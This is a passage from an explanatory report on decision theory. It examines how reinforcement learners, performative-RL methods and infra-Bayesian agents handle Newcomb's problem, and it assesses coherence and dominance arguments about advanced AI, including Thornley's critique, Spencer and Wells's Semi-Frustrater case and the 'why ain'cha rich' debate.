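These results are about learners that estimate the value of actions. Bell and colleagues leave open how the results extend to learners that build a model of the environment or adjust their action probabilities directly. They note that Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) found that learners that assign values to whole policies converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff by EDT's standard. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would record 10 for "always take one box" and 5 for "always take both", and converge to the first.

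Adjusting probabilities directly isn't enough to get this result. An ordinary policy-gradient learner estimates how its average reward would change if its policy changed and the environment did not. In Newcomb's problem, raising q then looks like replacing two-boxing, worth 5 + 10q, with one-boxing, worth 10q, so the estimated slope is −5 and the learner moves towards two-boxing. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the full slope, which has extra terms for how the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. Here the extra term is +10, because raising q makes both actions more valuable, so the full slope is +5 and a learner that follows it ends up one-boxing.

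*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the field of that name, which includes Basu and colleagues' work. A "performatively stable" policy is the best one for the environment that it brings about, a condition close to ratifiability. A "performatively optimal" policy is the best one when the comparison includes how the environment responds to each policy. In an example with one state and two actions, let t be the probability of the first action. For one value of the example's parameter, the first action earns 0.5 − 0.2t and the second earns 0.5 + 0.2t. The first action never earns more than the second, and the stable policy, which never uses it, averages 0.5. A policy that uses it a quarter of the time averages 0.525.

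In a simulated grid world, Basu and colleagues' learner reached a value of about 18, while one algorithm that looks for stable policies stayed near 0 and another improved little. This result is better evidence for the method than their convergence theorem, which allows a remaining gap of the same order as the most any policy could earn. The method also requires a known or estimated model of how the environment will respond.

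Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by deploying slightly different policies and comparing the results. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could try q = 0.49 and q = 0.51, find average payoffs of 7.45 and 7.55, and raise q. Chen and Huang prove that their method finds the optimal policy in reasonable time, but only for an objective that includes a bonus for randomising. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh the environment's response, so the resulting policy may randomise more than the original rewards justify.

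Drawing a whole policy at random can provide stability where no single policy does. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that draws a policy before each episode, in an environment that responds to the policy drawn, not the odds of drawing it. In the example where Death switches cities when the learner's probability of staying falls below 1/2, the learner could draw equally often from two policies, staying with probability 0.5 and staying with probability 0.499. Death then goes to each city half the time, and the learner averages 4.995. Always choosing the same city would average only 5 against the same sequence of Death's choices, so the learner has almost nothing to gain by switching. If Death responded to the overall probability of 0.4995, he would always go to Aleppo and the learner would want to stay in Damascus.

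Mandal shows that a learning algorithm can always reach a local version of this stability, even in discontinuous environments. But in some problems with several states, whatever mixture of policies the learner uses, it could gain substantially by switching to another policy. Stability also doesn't make one-boxing attractive in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes still yields 5 more in every environment that the learner's policies bring about.

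An environment can respond to what a learner would have done after a different history. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent with all its past rewards set to zero. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its action matches the simulated one, and −1 otherwise. An agent that always takes the same action gets the maximum reward without learning anything. An agent that learns from its rewards may act differently from its simulation and lose reward as a result.

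### Infra-Bayesian learners

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision and learning for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of hypotheses without weighting them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case.

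Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories in Newcomb's problem, but they argue for this without running the comparison. They simulated conventional learners only in other games. They acknowledge that EDT would also take one box, but say it would do so for the wrong reason. Their agent had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem, because they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

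The agent takes one box because it compares whole policies and lets the prediction change with the policy, not because it uses a worst-case rule. When it knows the predictor's accuracy, it has only one hypothesis for each policy, so the worst case is the ordinary expected value. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's worst-case rule, the prediction doesn't change with the policy, so an agent following that rule takes both boxes.

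The worst-case rule would matter if the agent didn't know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the accuracy could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. Always taking one box then averages at least $5, and always taking both boxes averages at least $2. Flipping a fair coin averages $5.50 at every accuracy, because Aryal and colleagues' predictor is equally likely to predict either choice when the policy has even odds. An agent following the worst-case rule would therefore flip the coin. (This calculation is original to this report.) An agent that thought 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely would instead take one box, for an average of $7.

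Aryal and colleagues' other experiments do show what the worst-case rule can add, though they don't involve a predictor. In one, the more rewarding of two options sometimes hides a trap with a penalty of 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian learner that put the chance at 1 percent hit the trap in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian learner with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6 relative to the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian learner.

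## Arguments that advanced agents avoid dominated strategies

According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, a capable agent will notice when its choices leave it worse off for certain and will stop making them, however it learned to choose. By this reasoning, it will then look like an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that gives each outcome a number (its utility) and each possibility a probability, and chooses whatever has the highest average utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) discusses why an AI would choose this way.

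Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes a short example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Somebody prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, each strongly enough to pay $20 for a taxi. Starting in San Jose, they ride to San Francisco, to Oakland, and back to San Jose, ending where they began but $60 poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a "money pump". The example involves no predictor, and a pure plan dominates the three rides, because staying in San Jose would have left the traveller in the same city with $60 more.

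A traveller who looks ahead can avoid this money pump. If each ride is available only once, they can see that going on to Oakland would lead them back to San Jose. They prefer San Francisco to San Jose, so they take the first ride and stop there.

But looking ahead can also cost money. Suppose that on Monday the traveller can book a trip to Oakland for $20. If they don't, they can take a free trip to San Francisco on Tuesday, or wait until Wednesday and choose between free trips to Oakland and San Jose. On Wednesday they would choose San Jose. On Tuesday they would foresee this and go to San Francisco instead. On Monday they foresee that they would end up in San Francisco, and they pay the $20 because they prefer Oakland. They could have gone to Oakland for free by not booking on Monday, waiting on Tuesday and choosing Oakland on Wednesday.

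A CDT buyer who pays $0.20 to cancel the Adversarial Offer suffers the same kind of certain loss, even though his preferences aren't cyclic. He maximises expected value on each day, and his utility for money stays the same. Having a utility function is therefore not enough to stop an agent from following a dominated plan.

### Whether a theorem proves it

The argument also includes the claim that an agent without a utility function will pursue dominated strategies. According to Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), writers on AI safety have cited theorems as proof of this for about fifteen years, but no theorem proves it. The best-known results, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that preferences that meet certain conditions can be represented by a utility function, but not that an agent who violates one of those conditions will pursue a dominated strategy.

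One of these conditions is completeness, which requires that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose that a traveller prefers a hotel in Oakland with breakfast to the same hotel without it, but has no preference between either of these and a hotel in San Francisco. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign San Francisco the same number as both Oakland options, which must have different numbers. The traveller might swap Oakland with breakfast for San Francisco, and then San Francisco for Oakland without breakfast, which is worse than what they started with. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under that rule they refuse the second swap, and their preferences remain incomplete.

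Some readers replied that the theorems Thornley discusses exist and relate to coherence, so his title is wrong. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter if the claim about dominated strategies is false. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and then considers variations.

A better reply on the other side is that, after refusing the second swap, the traveller has acted exactly like someone who ranks San Francisco above Oakland without breakfast. An observer who watched only this trip could describe the traveller as maximising some utility function, although another trip might call for a different function. This preserves part of the prediction about what capable agents will look like, but it doesn't supply the missing theorem.

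Pearce's theorem comes close to what people want from a coherence theorem, because in the games it covers, a player who avoids strictly dominated strategies acts as if maximising an expected payoff. But the theorem derives only the player's beliefs. It assumes the utilities, because it starts from a table of payoffs that can be averaged. It also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same whichever strategy they choose, so it leaves out an EDT agent who takes one box because of its expected payoff.

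Another objection is that the claim is too easy to satisfy. The taxi passenger may enjoy riding in taxis. The research group AI Impacts gives a similar example of people who fly to Paris and then come home. An airline could claim to have money-pumped them, but they wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that if an agent can care about whole histories, some utility function ranks whatever it did above everything else, so coherence alone rules out no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

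A money pump therefore reveals a mistake only if we already know roughly what the agent wants. We can safely assume that a bank's trading program should not pay fees to swap the same shares in a circle. We can assume this because we know the program's job, and no theorem about preferences could tell us that.

The agent must also be able to spot the dominated option. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who calculates the expected value of entering a building through each of three doors, writes the results on a card, and loses the card. She remembers that the middle door was worth 9 and that the others were worth 0 and 10, but not which of those two was worth 10. She should take the middle door, although she knows that one of the others is better. Spencer and Wells think this is true even if the right-hand door dominates the other two, as long as she has no time to work that out. Greater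 capability helps here because a faster reasoner would redo the calculation before reaching the building.

### What "dominated" has to mean

Suppose that an agent knows what it wants and can do the arithmetic. The advice to avoid dominated options can still be terrible. Spencer and Wells adapt an example from Joyce in which an extortionist offers to leave a moviegoer's car alone for $10. If she refuses, he will smash the windscreen, which costs $1,000 to replace, and she has every reason to believe him. Her payoffs in dollars are:

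| | Windscreen broken | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,010 | −10 |
| Refuse | −1,000 | 0 |

Refusing is $10 better in both columns, so by the bare definition it strictly dominates paying. But the moviegoer would return to a broken windscreen if she refused and an intact one if she paid, so she is choosing between −1,000 and −10. Comparing payoffs within a column makes sense only if the column would be the same whichever option she chose. For the same reason, a leader who commits to a dominated action in front of the follower is right to do so.

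One-boxers and two-boxers both reject the bare principle. They disagree about what to add to it.

Causal decision theorists add the condition that the agent has no causal influence over which column is true. Paying affects whether the windscreen gets broken, so the principle no longer forbids it. The principle does forbid one-boxing, because the agent's choice has no effect on what is in Newcomb's opaque box. Joyce, Lewis and Skyrms argue for two-boxing in this way. CDT implies the principle because it uses the same probabilities for the columns whichever act it evaluates.

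EDT implies a version of the dominance principle that requires states to be probabilistically independent of acts. If the probability of each column is the same given every act, then the expected payoffs of two acts are averages with the same weights, so the act that is better in every column must have the higher average. The windscreen example doesn't meet this condition either. Nor does Newcomb's problem, since taking only one box is evidence that it is full. The principle therefore doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends taking one box because that has the higher expected payoff. Jeffrey's theory still applies when acts and states are probabilistically dependent, which Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* treats as an advantage over Leonard Savage's earlier theory.

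The probabilistic version has an awkward consequence when a causal effect and a correlation cancel out. Suppose, in an original example, that a gene makes people both cautious and prone to an illness. Carriers always pay $10 for a vaccine, which halves their risk from 40 percent to 20. Non-carriers never buy it, and their risk is 20 percent. The illness is then equally common among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated, so somebody who doesn't know whether they carry the gene must treat it as independent of their choice. Skipping the vaccine saves $10 whether or not they fall ill, so under the probabilistic principle they should skip it, even though it would halve their risk. A defender of EDT can reply with the tickle defence. People who notice their own caution already have evidence that they carry the gene, and among carriers the illness does depend on the vaccine.

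Instead of acts, one can compare whole policies, including how a predictor will respond to each. Newcomb's payoffs then fall into different columns:

| | Predictor is right about the agent | Predictor is wrong about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of taking one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Policy of taking both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor never errs, only the first column is possible, and the policy of one-boxing dominates. If she sometimes errs, neither policy dominates the other, and one-boxing has the higher average payoff unless she does little better than chance. A causal decision theorist will object that the columns depend causally on the agent's act, because once the prediction has been made, the act determines whether it is right. The columns need not depend causally on a policy the agent adopted before the prediction, so it matters whether the agent chooses before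 or after it.

FDT and updateless decision theory both compare policies in a similar way. Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes "policy-based causal decision theory" for AI systems, because predictors and simulations of an agent's behaviour matter to what it should decide. The name alone doesn't determine what such a theory recommends. An agent following the policy-CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer examined chooses its policy after the seller's prediction, and still buys boxes.

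| Version | What has to stay fixed across the options | Who accepts it | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing | Neither side | Take both boxes |
| Causal | Which state is the true one | Followers of CDT | Take both boxes |
| Probabilistic | The probability of each state | Followers of EDT | No verdict from dominance; EDT takes one box |
| Whole policies | How the predictor responds to each policy | Followers of FDT and updateless theories | Take one box if the predictor is perfect; otherwise compare averages |

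"A capable agent avoids dominated strategies" is therefore several predictions, one for each definition of "dominated". In Newcomb's problem, two agents can each avoid dominated strategies by their own definition, with one receiving $1,000 and the other $1,000,000.

In *Newcomb's Problem*, a discussion paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the economist Menahem Yaari (2013) considers an agent for whom one action pays more in every contingency while the other has the higher expected payoff given that the agent takes it. He denies that there is a conflict here, arguing that the rule "keep away, as much as possible, from any dominated action" is consistent with taking the dominated action when that is appropriate. The words "as much as possible" allow other considerations to outweigh the rule, which makes it compatible with one-boxing. This consistency removes the paradox but does not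 show which action is appropriate. A two-boxer will say that it is perfectly possible to avoid the dominated action in Newcomb's problem, since one only has to pick up the second box.

### A dominated action that two-boxers might choose

Spencer and Wells think the causal version is false, although they are two-boxers themselves. It is usually considered beyond dispute, and they quote the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who calls a closely related principle "uncontroversial".

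Their counterexample has a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. One box holds $100 and the other nothing, and the agent gets whatever is in the box whose button she presses. A predictor called the Semi-Frustrater put the $100 in the box that she expected the agent not to choose. The agent may use either hand, and gets an extra $5 for using her right. But the predictor has scanned only half of the agent's brain. She is right 90 percent of the time about right-handed presses and only 50 percent of the time about left-handed ones. The payoffs in dollars are:

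| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | 105 | 5 |
| White, left hand | 100 | 0 |
| Black, right hand | 5 | 105 |
| Black, left hand | 0 | 100 |

For each button, the right hand pays $5 more than the left in both columns, and the agent can't affect which column is true. Yet right-handers average $15 and left-handers average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent will use her left hand, and so will choose an option that a single other option causally dominates.

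The left hand does the same job as the merchant's coin in Damascus. It costs $5, and it hides from the predictor which button the agent will press. An agent with a private coin would do better still by tossing it to choose a button and pressing with her right hand, for an average of $55. If the predictor can foresee the coin as well as she foresees other right-handed presses, the average falls back to $15, and the left hand is again the best way to stay hidden. (These calculations are original.)

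Spencer and Wells need to explain why an agent may ignore $5 here but must not ignore $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. They distinguish what is in fact best from what it is rational to choose. Suppose an agent can take one of three boxes. The middle box holds $9, one outer box holds $10, and the other is empty. The $10 box is in fact best, but if she doesn't know which box that is, she should take the $9. On their view, rationality requires her to choose the best option only when facts about what is best can guide her. For that, she must be able to know of a particular option that it is best, and she must still know this on the supposition that she chooses it. They call this condition "stable access".

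The second requirement matters in a variant with four boxes: a transparent box holding $9 and an opaque box on the left, and the same pair on the right. The predictor has put $10 in the opaque box on the opposite side from the agent's predicted choice and left the other opaque box empty. An agent who expects to take the left-hand $9 can infer that the right-hand opaque box holds $10. But if she supposes that she will take that box, she must expect the predictor to have foreseen this and put the $10 on the left. Her inference no longer holds once she plans to act on it, so she should settle for $9.

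In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that two-boxing pays more than one-boxing whatever the opaque box holds, and she still knows this on the supposition that she will take both. She therefore has stable access and must take both boxes. This is Spencer and Wells's "Objective Argument" for two-boxing, which doesn't rely on causal dominance. In the Semi-Frustrater case, no option stays best once the agent expects to choose it, so the facts about what is best can't guide her and she is free to use her left hand.

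The explanation has a weakness. No right-handed press is stably the best of the four options, but whatever the agent supposes about her choice, pressing white with her right hand would pay $5 more than pressing white with her left. Spencer and Wells's rule covers only knowledge that an option is the best of all, and a defender of causal dominance can ask why stable knowledge that one particular option beats another should be irrelevant. The agent in the three-box example had no such knowledge, because she couldn't identify a box that was better than the middle one.

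The same rule lets Spencer and Wells treat a plan differently from its steps. Ahmed believes that in Newcomb insurance one must reject causal dominance for sequences of acts, and he thinks nobody has a good reason to do that while accepting it for single acts. Spencer and Wells accept his verdict in that case (take one box and bet on the predictor) if the agent makes one choice among whole plans, since no plan is stably the best. If she chooses one stage at a time, they follow CDT, because she may have stable access at each stage.

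One-boxers can resist the Objective Argument by disputing which option is in fact best. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that an option's objective value might be its expected value given all the facts that the choice gives no evidence about. The choice is evidence about what Newcomb's opaque box contains, so one-boxing is best on this measure. Spencer and Wells reply that in the Frustrater, even if box A does hold the $100, Ahmed's measure implies that the agent objectively ought to take the $40 envelope, which they find very hard to believe. It does sound wrong. But a one-boxer could grant that an adviser who saw inside the boxes would say "take A", or in Newcomb's problem "take both", and deny that an agent who hasn't seen inside must obey. Two-boxers have a strong answer in Newcomb's problem, where the agent already knows what the adviser would say. But whether she should follow that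 advice, when following it is evidence that the opaque box is empty, is very nearly the original dispute.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually prefer a shorter argument, that two-boxers should stop claiming to be the rational ones because one-boxers predictably end up richer. David Lewis named his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" after this taunt.

Joyce's influential reply is that one-boxers and two-boxers faced different opportunities. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's summary, CDT makes the best of its situation and EDT doesn't, if we hold fixed whether the money is in the box. Spencer and Wells call the difference "unequal environmental fortune". One-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that contain more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that contain a thousand.

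One can put numbers on this. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the averages are (original arithmetic from the standard payoffs and those of the Semi-Frustrater):

| | Money in the room | Money the agent leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, one-boxers | $901,000 | $900,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, two-boxers | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Semi-Frustrater, right-handers | $105 | $15 |
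| Semi-Frustrater, left-handers | $105 | $50 |

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up $799,000 richer than two-boxers on average. Their rooms contain $800,000 more, and they give up $1,000 by taking only one box. A difference in rooms can't explain why right-handers are poorer in the Semi-Frustrater problem, because everyone there chooses in a room with $105 in it. Spencer and Wells therefore think that being poorer is evidence of irrationality in the Semi-Frustrater problem but not in Newcomb's.

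The reply is sound but incomplete, because it treats an agent's room as a matter of luck. The predictor looked at the agents and gave the better rooms to those she expected to take one box. Two-boxers can accept this, since they already grant that it is better to become a one-boxer before she looks. The taunt therefore shows that the policy of one-boxing earns more. Concluding that the act is rational requires the further premise that agents should choose acts by the policies they belong to, which causal decision theorists reject.

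Another reply is that any decision theory can be made to look bad. If a patron gave $1,000 to everyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else, EDT agents would leave with less, but nobody would count this against EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that every theory earns less than some rival in a problem that rewards people just for using that rival.

This reply answers the crudest version of the taunt. It doesn't fully cover Newcomb's problem, where the predictor would pay even someone who reliably takes one box out of superstition. It also fails where agents voluntarily pay for a losing bet, as CDT buyers do in the Adversarial Offer. The patron can deny EDT agents a reward, but he has no general way to get them to hand over money voluntarily.

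The taunt can also support a plainly dominated act. In Borchert and Spencer's combined case, EDT agents who pay for the free envelope end up $20 richer than people who don't. By the taunt's standard this is a success for EDT, even though paying is a mistake under almost any principle of dominance over acts.

The statistician Arvid Sjölander thinks such arguments go wrong because nobody says what it means for a decision theory to do well. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), he complains that Joyce declares CDT right about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares declare it wrong, without either side giving a formal standard. He proposes imagining an intervention, such as education, that makes everyone in a population follow the same theory, and comparing the average results across theories.

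This standard rules out a bad version of the argument from wealth, which compares the people who happen to make each choice rather than what would happen if everyone made it. In the smoking lesion problem, non-smokers are healthier than smokers, but if smoking is harmless, making everyone quit would not remove the lesions or improve anyone's health.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the result depends on when the intervention happens. If it comes before the predictor examines anyone, a population of one-boxers ends up far richer than one of two-boxers. If it comes after she has filled the boxes, two-boxing earns everybody an extra $1,000. (This application is original.) Both comparisons measure performance soundly, and choosing between them requires deciding whether a person standing in front of the boxes should reason as if the prediction were still to come.
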